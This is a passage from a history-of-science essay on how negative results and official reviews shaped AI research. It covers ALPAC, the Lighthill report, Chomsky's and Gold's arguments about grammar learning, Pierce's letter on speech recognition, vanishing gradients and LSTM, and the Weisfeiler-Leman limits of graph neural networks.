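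ALPAC's accounts suggest that part of the decline in funding came before its report. An appendix puts government support at $19,806,696 over roughly a decade: $11,906,600 from the Department of Defense, $6,585,227 from the NSF and $1,314,869 from the CIA. The Air Force, the largest source, gave $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 but only $561,000 in 1962 and $680,000 in 1965. The exception was 1964, when it spent just over $2 million and its translation machine became fully operational. The CIA's grants to Georgetown University, which had one of the largest projects, ran out in March 1963, seven months before the agencies asked for a review. The NSF, however, was still making grants of more than $200,000 in the middle of 1965.

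Hutchins lists four university projects that ended before ALPAC reported: Washington and Michigan in 1962, Georgetown in 1963 and Harvard in 1964. Two others continued for years after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC therefore cannot have caused all the closures, nor did it end every project at once. It better explains why American agencies stayed away from machine translation for so long afterwards, much as *Perceptrons* gave people a reason not to return to neural networks.

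Hutchins also thought the total of almost $20 million was misleading. It included the committee's own expenses, $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and Air Force money that had probably gone into computer equipment. He estimated that American research on machine translation had actually cost $12 million to $13 million, which he still considered a lot for such a poor return.

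His more serious criticisms are that ALPAC made an unfair comparison and considered too narrow a need. It printed its four samples beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were easier to read. But the builders of the 1954 system had designed it for a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article they had not been prepared for. Two of the four later systems were still prototypes, which the report did not mention. ALPAC also considered only the American government's need for Russian texts in English. A country whose scientists publish in the world's main scientific language needs translation less than a company that sells in ten countries or an institution like the European Community.

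Research continued in Europe and Japan, where those needs were greater. Georgetown's system stayed in use at the European atomic energy laboratory in Ispra, Italy. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978. Significant American government support returned only in the 1990s, when ARPA took up the subject after a 1992 report on Japan's progress.

Hutchins agreed with ALPAC that the translations of the time were bad and that translators needed better tools. The committee's measurements hold up fairly well for the systems and customer agencies it studied. It concluded that machine translation was not worth the money to those agencies at the time, but the wider public took this to mean that machine translation was impossible.

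### Lighthill's three categories

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. The council published Lighthill's survey together with comments by four scientists. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagreed mainly about how to divide up the field.

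Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters or work out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", was the bridge between them. He also counted programs without bodies, such as those that played chess or solved puzzles, as robots if they mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job.

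He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, and little in B. Since only B linked the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field. He expected it to split within 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering, psychology and biology.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten choices at every step, it faces 100 possible plans of two steps and 10 billion of ten steps. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. Lighthill argued that programs coped only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about a particular problem. The best chess programs played like good amateurs, which he credited to the human skill in their formulas for judging a position. He thought a general-purpose program that could learn to use a large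 body of knowledge was out of reach in the twentieth century.

Like Bar-Hillel's example, this is a sound objection to one way of building programs, followed by an unproven prediction that nobody will find another. Lighthill also called machine translation the field's most notorious disappointment. He cited the conclusion of the earlier ALPAC review and added that later work had not weakened it, though by then few Americans had funding to attempt such work.

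The categories also favoured Lighthill's conclusion. A robot that turned out to be useful belonged in A, and one that explained something about people belonged in C, which left mostly failures in B. Terry Winograd's 1972 program, which discussed a table of toy blocks in ordinary English, had given many researchers new hope for the field as a whole. Lighthill admired it but counted it chiefly as a contribution to the psychology of language. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in his comment that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

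John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, made the same objection more sharply in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity, studying information and problem solving independently of any application or brain. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a way to reduce it. Lighthill had also praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as proof that conventional engineering did better than AI. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that an aircraft would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

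McCarthy depended on government money for AI, but he criticized his colleagues as well as defending them. He complained that many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, regretted published predictions that had failed, and judged the field "only moderately successful". He and Lighthill had similar views of what AI had achieved by 1973, but they disagreed about whether slow progress on a hard problem was a reason to stop funding it.

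### What the council wanted, and what followed

Lighthill presented his survey as the independent view of a lay person after two months of reading and correspondence. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found archival evidence that the Science Research Council had given the report "a preliminary steer". Agar also traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, so the council's choice of Lighthill may have been enough to produce a critical report.

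The council had reasons to want a negative answer. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes worries about cost, because the groups at Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers. Edinburgh, the larger centre, was also quarrelling internally. Of its three leading figures, Richard Gregory had left in 1970, Donald Michie wanted more money for machine intelligence, and the university was considering moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's group to its own department. Michie had already given the council something close to Lighthill's map. According to Agar, his diagram from the mid-1960s showed automation and brain research as two weights joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

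Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he told the body that funded category B research that the category would lose prestige and eventually funding if it kept failing. Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson were among the Americans who wrote to Flowers after the report came out. A few years earlier, they had abandoned neural networks for a symbolic robot at SRI.

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly as a result". An introduction to an online copy of the report describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, though it adds that research continued. Neither source gives spending figures, so the size of the cut is unclear. The effects on people are better documented. Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill, coined the term "cognitive science" in his published comment, and moved to Sussex in 1974. Michie lost influence at Edinburgh. Lighthill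 claimed in 1982 that this had helped AI there flourish, but he was defending his own report.

### Was there a worldwide AI winter in the 1970s?

Popular histories often go further and blame Lighthill for an AI winter that spread from Britain to the United States. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in a Communications of the ACM column, citing the growth of SIGART, the ACM's AI group. SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled by mid-1978, when it included one in every eleven ACM members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books.

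These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about funding. Membership costs little and does not require a grant or even a job in AI. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin included among the field's researchers a "diffuse set" in other areas who thought AI might be relevant to them. A laboratory could lose half its contracts without any of its staff leaving SIGART, and membership might even rise if they found posts at universities that were new to the subject. The figures also come from a mainly American society, so they don't show what happened in Britain.

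Any cuts by ARPA would have fallen mainly on MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but Haigh gives no annual figures to show their size. Even a sharp fall in funding could have resulted from the Mansfield amendment and the 1973 restriction on ARPA rather than from Lighthill's report. The evidence supports a setback in Britain and probably some years of reduced funding at some famous American laboratories, but not a worldwide AI winter that began with one report.

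### How a review differs from a theorem

ALPAC and Lighthill reported directly to the agencies that paid for the research, and their clearest effects were limited to work those agencies funded. ALPAC hurt machine translation research in the United States, while European and Japanese projects continued. Lighthill hurt AI research in Britain, but SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, grew. Minsky and Papert's theorems, by contrast, applied to perceptrons in every country, but funders had to learn about them from someone else.

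Funders who commission a review also choose the question and the reviewers, sometimes after they have begun to make up their minds. The CIA had stopped paying Georgetown before ALPAC existed, and the Science Research Council gave Lighthill guidance before he started. In such cases, the funder might have made the cut without the review. The review still matters because it gives officials a respectable reason for the cut and makes it awkward for their successors to reverse it.

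Researchers got around the perceptron theorems by adding a hidden layer, but building a slightly different machine doesn't overturn an official review. ALPAC at least published its formula and prices, so a later reader can redo the calculation with new prices. Lighthill's judgement about category B includes no similar calculation to redo. In Britain it took another review to reopen the question. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI again and recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. The research council accepted a plan for intelligent knowledge-based systems from a meeting the month before, and the work became part of the Alvey programme, a national effort in advanced computing.

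## How did proofs about grammar affect statistical models of language?

Warren Weaver's suggestion that neighbouring words could settle a word's meaning was part of a wider statistical approach to language. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 successive letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and counted how often each short sequence occurred. According to *Finitary Models*, a chapter on such methods, Claude Shannon revived the idea in 1948. He treated a message as the output of a random process in which the probability of each symbol depends on earlier ones. A bigram model applies this to words by recording how often each word follows another in a large body of text. An n-gram model uses a longer run of earlier words, up to a fixed number.

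### Nested sentences

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), the linguist Noam Chomsky studied finite-state grammars, a broader class that includes all n-gram models. Such a grammar has a fixed number of states and produces a word each time it moves from one state to another. Its current state is its only record of the words so far. In an n-gram model, that state is just the last few words.

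Chomsky's simplest example is a language in which every sentence consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. If a grammar with k states generates all of these sentences, then at least two of the first k + 1 must leave it in the same state when their a's end, because it has only k states. If those two sentences have three and five a's, for example, the grammar can start as in the longer one and finish as in the shorter one, which gives five a's followed by three b's. So any finite-state grammar that generates every sentence in the language also generates strings outside it.

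English has similar patterns. "If" pairs with "then" and "either" with "or", and each pair can contain the other. In "If either it rains or it snows, then the match is off", a grammar that has just produced "either" must keep track of two words still to come, in the right order. There are 2ᵐ ways to open m such pairs before closing any, and each needs a different ending, so the grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states, or 1,024 for ten pairs. If nesting in English has no limit, no finite number of states is enough.

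The theorem about a's and b's is beyond dispute, but applying it to English requires assuming that nesting has no limit, although nobody could follow a sentence with ten open pairs. Chomsky conceded that a finite-state grammar could cover English if sentences had a maximum length, since even a list of sentences is such a grammar, but he thought it would be too complex to be of much use or interest. The philosopher Patrick Suppes objected in *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages* that people rarely nest clauses deeply, and that a theory that leaves this out misses a major fact about speech. Both positions are reasonable, because Chomsky wanted to explain the structure of English and Suppes wanted to describe what people say. An engineer who only needs to rank sentences of ordinary length can accept the theorem and still use a finite-state model.

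Chomsky also offered a solution, phrase-structure grammar. Such a grammar can contain the rule that a sentence may consist of "if", a sentence, "then" and another sentence. Because the rule applies to its own output, it can produce nesting of any depth. *Mechanical Translation* (Yngve, Applegate and colleagues, 1956), a progress report from the MIT group Chomsky belonged to, includes the theorem that phrase-structure grammars can describe every finite-state language and others too. Phrase-structure rules can also have probabilities, so the theorem counts against models with a fixed number of states, not against the use of statistics.

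### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky had a separate argument against statistical models of grammar. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that no two neighbouring words in the first had ever occurred together, so he concluded in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that any statistical model would reject both strings as equally "remote" from English.

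Chomsky wrongly assumed that an unseen sentence must have a probability of zero, as Manning (2003) points out in *Probabilistic Syntax*. Whether it does depends on how the model estimates probabilities. A bigram model multiplies the probability of the first word by the probability of each later word given the one before it. If the model takes these probabilities directly from counts, a pair of words that never occurred in the text gets zero, and so does any sentence that contains it, grammatical or not. But statisticians can instead reserve some probability for events that have not yet occurred, and I. J. Good had already published a method for doing so in 1953, which he and Alan Turing had devised.

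Reserving probability removes the zeros but does not by itself separate the two strings. If every unseen pair gets the same small probability, they still come out about equal. The model also needs some way to treat similar words alike. Fernando Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, used a bigram model that sorts words into 16 hidden classes. The probability that word y follows word x is

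p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the classes c. Nobody tells the program what the classes are. It finds the ones that best fit its training text, which in Pereira's test came from newspapers. If words like "green" often come before words like "ideas", the model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability without having seen the pair. The classes also reduce the amount of data needed. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a full table of pairs has 400 million entries, while the two smaller tables in Pereira's formula have 640,000 between them.

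Pereira's model assigned Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. The model is finite-state, so Chomsky's theorem about nesting applies to it, but telling these two strings apart does not require handling nesting.

Sprouse and colleagues (2018) calculated from three-word sequences that the original was only about 38 times as probable as the reversal, though the exact ratio matters little. They agreed that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings, which is a narrower claim than saying that probability measures grammaticality. Pereira compared two orderings of the same five words, so the rarity of the words largely cancelled out. In other comparisons, a long grammatical sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical string of common ones. Pereira's test therefore doesn't refute Chomsky's more cautious statement that there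 is no general relation between how often a string occurs and whether it is grammatical.

The AI researcher Peter Norvig agrees in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that a Markov model of word sequences cannot capture all of language. But he argues that Chomsky dismisses every probabilistic model because of the faults of one from fifty years earlier.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from examples alone. Johnson (2004) explains the set-up in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The learner receives an endless sequence of correct sentences in which every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, it guesses the language. It succeeds if at some point it guesses correctly and never changes that guess. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every such sequence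 for every language in the class.

Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. A small example is enough to show why. Let L₁ contain the sentences "good" and "very good", let L₂ add "very very good", and so on, so that Lₙ allows up to n uses of "very". The infinite language L∞ allows any number. An adversary can defeat any learner as follows:

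1. It presents the sentences of L₁ over and over until the learner guesses L₁. If the learner never does, it has failed to learn L₁.
2. It adds the new sentence of L₂ and repeats all the sentences of L₂ until the learner guesses L₂. Everything the learner has heard so far also belongs to L₂, so this is a fair sequence for L₂.
3. It continues in the same way with L₃, L₄ and the rest.

If the learner never gets past some stage n, it fails to learn Lₙ. If it gets past every stage, it eventually receives every sentence of L∞ but changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails to learn L∞. Either way, the class contains a language that the learner cannot learn from some sequence of that language's sentences.

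A learner given only correct sentences cannot discover that its guess is too large. If the true language is L₅ and the learner guesses L∞, every sentence it receives will fit the guess. A learner that also receives incorrect sentences, labelled as such, can correct this error, and Gold showed that it can learn even a very broad class, the context-sensitive languages.

Gold's theorem is about classes of languages and does not show that any individual language is unlearnable. A learner that always guesses English learns English perfectly. Johnson found that several authors had missed this, including some who rejected the conclusion others drew from the theorem. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, who trained neural networks on language, wrote in 1996 that sentences with relative clauses might make a language unlearnable according to Gold. But the proof does not depend on a language's internal structure.

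### From Gold's theorem to innate grammar

Many psychologists believe that children rarely learn from corrections to their grammar. If children could consider every possible language, the argument goes, Gold's theorem implies that they couldn't learn the right one. Since they do learn to speak, they must start with constraints on what a language can be. These constraints seem too complicated for an infant to have learned, so they must be innate.

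Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible sequence but has no time limit. A child has to succeed only on the sort of speech that children normally hear, and can end up with a language slightly different from its parents', but must do so within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires its language after about 4,280,000 sentences. A class of languages can be learnable in either sense without being learnable in the other. The theorem also does not cover whether constraints are innate or specific to language.

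Johnson reports that a psychologist at a 1998 Rutgers seminar said Gold's theorem had a "chilling effect" on psychology when it first became widely known in the field. One remark is thin evidence for a change across a whole discipline. Johnson documents the opposite effect in computer science and mathematical logic, where Gold's work started a new field of learning theory. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, writes that Gold's definition of learnability remained popular until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced one that allows a small error ε and a small chance of failure δ.

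### Two ways around the theorem

One response was that children could notice which sentences they never hear. Johnson replies that the theorem covers every learner, including those that notice absences. That is correct as long as the adversary can present sentences in any order, but absences become informative if sentences occur with stable probabilities. Suppose a tenth of the sentences spoken in L∞ use "very" more than twice. The chance of hearing 100 sentences without one is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a learner that has heard none has good reason to prefer L₂.

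James Horning developed this idea in his 1969 Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, two years after Gold's paper. He assumed that a phrase-structure grammar with probabilities on its rules generates each sentence independently. The learner gives each candidate grammar a prior probability, higher for simpler grammars, and multiplies it by the probability that the grammar would produce the observed sentences. It guesses the grammar with the highest product.

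In one example, Horning used ten strings of a's and b's, with 32 letters in all and an even number of a's in each string. One candidate grammar generates every possible string, and another generates only those with an even number of a's. The first is simpler, and Horning's prior made it 2⁸, or 256, times as probable. But it has four options at every letter, while the second has three, so the second is (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as likely to produce the ten strings. Combined with the prior, this makes the second grammar about 40 times as probable as the first, even though the learner has seen no incorrect strings.

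Horning proved that the probability of guessing anything but the best grammar shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Sequences on which the learner fails still exist, as Gold's theorem implies, but they become vanishingly unlikely.

Dana Angluin found another way around the theorem in 1980 by restricting the class. She showed that a class is learnable in Gold's sense if every language in it has a finite "telltale" set of sentences that no smaller language in the class contains in full, and a program can list that set. L∞ has no telltale, because any finite set of its sentences fits inside some Lₙ. Without L∞, the class is easy to learn, because the learner can always guess the smallest language that fits. Such a restriction still limits what the learner considers, so Angluin's result is compatible with innate grammar, but it shows that the class can be infinite and that the constraint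 need not mention grammar.

### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC review, attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous" (quoted in IEEE, 2021). He thought general-purpose recognition was far away and special-purpose recognition was severely limited.

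In *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Furui (2015) summarises Pierce's technical argument as the claim that people hear much less than they think. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker is better at guessing the words. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would need intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. Like Bar-Hillel, he drew a much stronger conclusion about machines from a good observation about people. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money.

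Furui writes that Pierce's letter led to a judgement that speech recognition was pointless, which stopped the work at Bell Labs. The work resumed a few years later under Fumitada Itakura, who was visiting from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Furui presents this as common knowledge and cites no internal documents. Pierce was a senior manager at Bell Labs, so he could have ended the work without writing to a journal, and the letter may have announced a decision he had already made. By 1988 the laboratory had a broad programme again. *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988) describes systems that recognised connected words from vocabularies of up to several hundred words.

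The letter had less effect on other sponsors. In May 1971, less than two years after it appeared, a study group under Allen Newell drew up a plan for an ARPA speech programme, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online teaching text.

### The IBM speech group

IBM also started a large project on continuous speech. Frederick Jelinek, an electrical engineer who specialised in information theory, led the group from 1972 to 1993, according to his page at Johns Hopkins University. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that management thought the project needed linguists and temporarily transferred three to it. Most of the others were volunteers from IBM's computer science department, and only four people knew anything about speech. The physicist Robert Mercer joined because IBM had hired him for another group and then abolished it before he arrived. Like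 many of the people who revived neural networks in the 1980s, the group's main figures came from outside the field.

The statistical method treats recognition as a choice among possible sentences. Given a sound recording A, the program looks for the word sequence W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound. The second is the probability of the sentence itself, which an n-gram model, for example, can supply. "I ate two eggs" and "I eight too eggs" sound the same, so the first factor cannot separate them, but the second is much higher for the first sentence. Using sentence probabilities in this way is a crude version of the guessing that Pierce had noticed in human listeners, and it needs large tables of counts but nothing like a native speaker's intelligence.

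Chomsky wrote in 1969 that the notion of the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless one". Hermann Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, says that most experts in language processing and AI agreed with him, and that Jelinek did not care. In 1988 IBM extended the statistical approach to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Ney built statistical systems, so his account of his opponents' beliefs is not neutral.

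### What LLMs add to the dispute

LLMs learn from huge collections of text, almost all of it without labelled errors. Their fluent, grammatical output is strong evidence against the claim that statistical learning cannot acquire grammar. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, because an LLM trains on trillions of words and a child hears a few million sentences.

LLMs do not contradict Gold's theorem, because nobody requires them to identify a language exactly. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that this difference matters by keeping Gold's adversary but asking the learner only to produce new correct sentences. They proved that some learner can do this for any countable collection of infinite languages, though it may produce only part of the language.

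Chomsky has also argued that we can learn nothing about human language from LLMs because they would learn impossible languages just as well. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on altered versions, some with shuffled or reversed words. The models learned English more efficiently. But in 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues ran similar tests on more languages and found that in most cases the model learned the altered version about as easily as the original. It is therefore still unclear how closely the languages these models learn most easily match those that humans learn most easily.

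### How much of the delay did the proofs cause?

Statistical methods came into wide use in language processing about three decades after Chomsky first attacked them. Pereira calls the growth in computer speed and storage the "proximate cause" of their later success. Horning's 1969 thesis, which offered an answer to Gold, supports this explanation. Even for a tiny grammar, such as the one for strings with an even number of a's, Horning's method had to consider several hundred to a few thousand candidate grammars, of which only about 20 fitted the sample. A grammar two or three times as complex would have meant considering millions or billions, and no computer available to Horning could apply the method to English.

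There is also evidence that the arguments kept people away. Horning wrote at the time that computer scientists had mostly ignored the problem of learning grammars for ten years, "perhaps because of Chomsky's negative views on its solvability". Pereira describes attitudes that more computing power would not have changed. He writes that researchers on language took sides for reasons that were "as much personal and ideological as scientific", and that people interested in how children learn language seem to have ignored Horning's result.

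IBM's work on speech and translation allows a rough comparison. Its speech group was using statistics in the 1970s, but the company did not begin statistical translation until 1988. Chomsky's theorem applied equally to the word models in both, so it can't explain the delay. A stronger prejudice against statistics among translation researchers might explain it, but so might the need for large bilingual texts and the loss of American funding after the ALPAC report.

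Nobody built a good statistical system in the 1960s, probably mainly because they lacked data and computing power. Chomsky's arguments better explain why so few linguists were working on one when computers became fast enough. His theorem about nesting was probably less damaging than his unproven claim about "colorless green ideas", which would have ruled out every statistical model, not just one class, if true. A linguist who knew Good's 1953 paper could have challenged that claim in 1957 without a computer.

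## When does a negative result speed research up?

Gold's theorem may have discouraged some psychologists, but it also started a new field, perhaps because Gold showed what kind of data would help a learner. Three later negative results in machine learning pointed even more directly to ways around the limits they identified. They concern networks that process sequences, networks that process graphs, and methods for finding the underlying factors in data.

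### Vanishing gradients

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds the outputs of its hidden units back into them at the next step, so it can keep information from early in the sequence and use it later. Backpropagation trains such a network by treating each time step as a separate layer and passing error signals back from the last step towards the first. Around 1990, this method worked when the gap between an input and the output that depended on it was short, but usually failed when the gap was long.

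Sepp Hochreiter explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, outline his analysis. In the simplest case, a single unit feeds itself through a weight w. Passing an error signal δ back by one step multiplies it by w and by the slope of the unit's response. After q steps, the signal is

δ(t − q) = δ(t) × (w × slope₁) × (w × slope₂) × … × (w × slope_q)

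The slope of the S-shaped curve is o(1 − o), which is never more than 0.25, so with a weight of 1 the error signal shrinks at least fourfold at each step. After ten steps, at most about one millionth of it (0.25¹⁰) is left, and the early inputs have almost no influence on training. In a larger network, the signal between two units is a sum over the paths connecting them, and each path contributes the product of the factors along it. If every factor is well below 1, all the products shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

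Larger weights don't reliably help, because they push the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. If the weight is 10 and the unit's previous output was close to 1, the slope is about 0.000045 and the factor only 0.00045. A weight above 4 can also make the factor greater than 1 when the output is near 0.5. The signal then explodes, as a factor of 2 becomes 1,024 after ten steps. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the corrections from both recent and distant inputs.

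Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, published a similar analysis and proved a more general result, that a network storing a bit of information cannot both resist noise and learn efficiently by gradient descent. To store the bit reliably, the network has to resist noise, which in their analysis means pulling small disturbances back towards a stable state. This pull also wipes out the effect of small changes, which is what a gradient measures.

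Their smallest test used a single unit, which had to remember which of two classes a sequence belonged to. The first three inputs gave the class, and the rest were random noise. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the starting weight small. With much longer sequences, it failed from most starting points.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the gap grows, not that training a recurrent network on a particular task is impossible. They suggested starting with short sequences or building in prior knowledge, and they tested several other training methods. On one test problem, parity, only two of the six methods succeeded. One of them, a random search called simulated annealing, took about ten times as long to train as the other methods.

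### How LSTM keeps the factor at one

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived their fix, long short-term memory (LSTM), directly from the formula. An error signal stays the same size if w × slope equals 1 at every step. The simplest way to achieve this is to give the unit a straight-line response with a slope of 1 and a connection to itself with a weight of 1. The unit then copies its own value from step to step, and an error signal can pass back through 1,000 steps unchanged.

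On its own, such a unit is a poor memory, because every later input adds to the stored value. LSTM therefore surrounds it with gates, which are units that output a number between 0 and 1 and multiply other signals by it. The stored value s changes according to

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

where g is the incoming signal and i is the input gate. When i is near 0, the memory ignores the input. A second gate controls when the rest of the network can use the stored value. The network learns from examples when to open and close both gates.

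LSTM doesn't contradict the 1994 theorem, which assumes that a network protects its memory by pulling its state back after a disturbance. An LSTM memory cell doesn't pull its state back, but uses a closed gate to keep disturbances out.

Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* compares LSTM with older methods on a task where a network has to recall the first symbol of a sequence at the end. One standard gradient method never succeeded with a gap of ten steps, even after 5 million training sequences. LSTM succeeded every time with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. On a harder version, LSTM needed 30,000 sequences with a gap of about 50 steps and only 49,000 with a gap of 1,000.

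The repair took six years from Hochreiter's thesis, and other researchers tried different ones in the meantime. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* starts from the same product of derivatives as the 1994 paper. Researchers could compare these ideas quickly on short artificial tasks, but some of the tasks were too easy. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that guessing the weights at random solved several of them faster than the algorithms whose strengths the tasks were meant to show.

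Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised Hochreiter's thesis, wrote in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that the vanishing gradient problem motivated all his group's deep learning research in the 1990s and 2000s. This is good evidence about one group, but the same result may have put other researchers off, because the wider field was losing people in the late 1990s and vanishing gradients were one of its known difficulties. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) still described vanishing and exploding gradients as "widely known issues".

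### One ring or two triangles?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or people joined by friendships. Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node starts with numbers that describe it, and in every round it combines them with its neighbours' numbers. To describe the whole graph, the network adds up or averages the results over all the nodes. By 2018 researchers had applied such networks to protein interactions and product recommendations, but there was little theory about what the networks could represent.

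That October, two groups published the same limit. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, compared message passing with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure from 1968 for telling whether two graphs have different structures. The test works as follows:

1. Give every node the same colour, or colour the nodes by their labels if they have any.
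2. Give each node a new colour that depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour.
3. Repeat the second step until it produces no further distinctions. If the graphs ever differ in how many nodes have some colour, their structures are different.

If the counts always match, the graphs may still be different. The two papers proved that message passing can't distinguish any two graphs that this test can't. Two nodes get the same new colour only if their old colours matched and their neighbours' old colours did too. If the network gave nodes with matching colours the same numbers in the previous round, it combines identical inputs for these two nodes and must give them the same numbers again. This holds in every round, whatever the weights.

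For example, suppose one graph is a single ring of six nodes and the other is two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours. All the nodes start with the same colour and have two neighbours of that colour, so they all change to the same new colour in every round. The colours therefore don't distinguish the two graphs, and a network doesn't either. If each node starts with 1 and adds its neighbours' numbers to its own in each round, every node has 3 after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three, so the total is 162 for both graphs.

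The difficulty depends on the nodes looking alike at the start. If one node in each graph had a special label, the test could separate the graphs after two rounds. In the ring, the label would affect nodes two steps away, while in the other graph it would affect only nodes in the same triangle.

### The race for more expressive networks

Both papers also proposed fixes. Xu and colleagues found that several popular networks were weaker than the test because they averaged the neighbours' numbers or took the largest. They built the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which adds the numbers instead, because a sum, unlike an average, can distinguish two identical neighbours from three. They proved that GIN can match the test.

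They then compared the networks on two collections of Reddit discussions in which all the nodes start with the same number. The averaging networks did no better than chance, with 50% accuracy on the collection with two categories and 20% on the one with five. GIN reached 92.4% and 57.5%.

Morris and colleagues went beyond the test by passing messages between groups of nodes. With groups of three, the two triangles contain two groups whose nodes are all joined to one another, while the ring contains none. The following year, Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019) got similar power from matrix multiplication in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*. A graph can be written as a table with a 1 for each pair of joined nodes and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself counts the two-step routes between each pair. Two joined nodes in a triangle also have a two-step route between them, through the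 third node, but joined nodes in the six-node ring don't.

Maron and colleagues cited the two 2018 proofs as the reason to look for more expressive models. *Distance Encoding* (2020) likewise says that researchers turned to designing networks more powerful than the test because message passing inherits the test's limits. These statements are better evidence of the proofs' influence than a rise in citations would be, since graph neural networks were already popular and the number of papers about them would probably have grown anyway.

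Methods that pass messages between groups of nodes are more expressive, but they need much more computation. The graphs in one of the Reddit collections have about 430 nodes on average, which makes about 13 million groups of three per graph of that size. In *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, Morris and Rattan (2019) called making such methods expressive and scalable without overfitting an important open problem. They proposed a version that needs less computation because each group exchanges messages with fewer others.

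It's also unclear how often the extra power is useful. Morris and colleagues cut the average error by 54% relative to ordinary message passing on 12 tasks predicting properties of molecules, but their gains in classifying graphs were slight. *Graph Kernels* (2020), a survey of an older family of methods, notes that the Weisfeiler-Leman test works in most practical cases. Markus Zopf reported in 2022 that the test could already identify almost all the graphs in most standard data sets.

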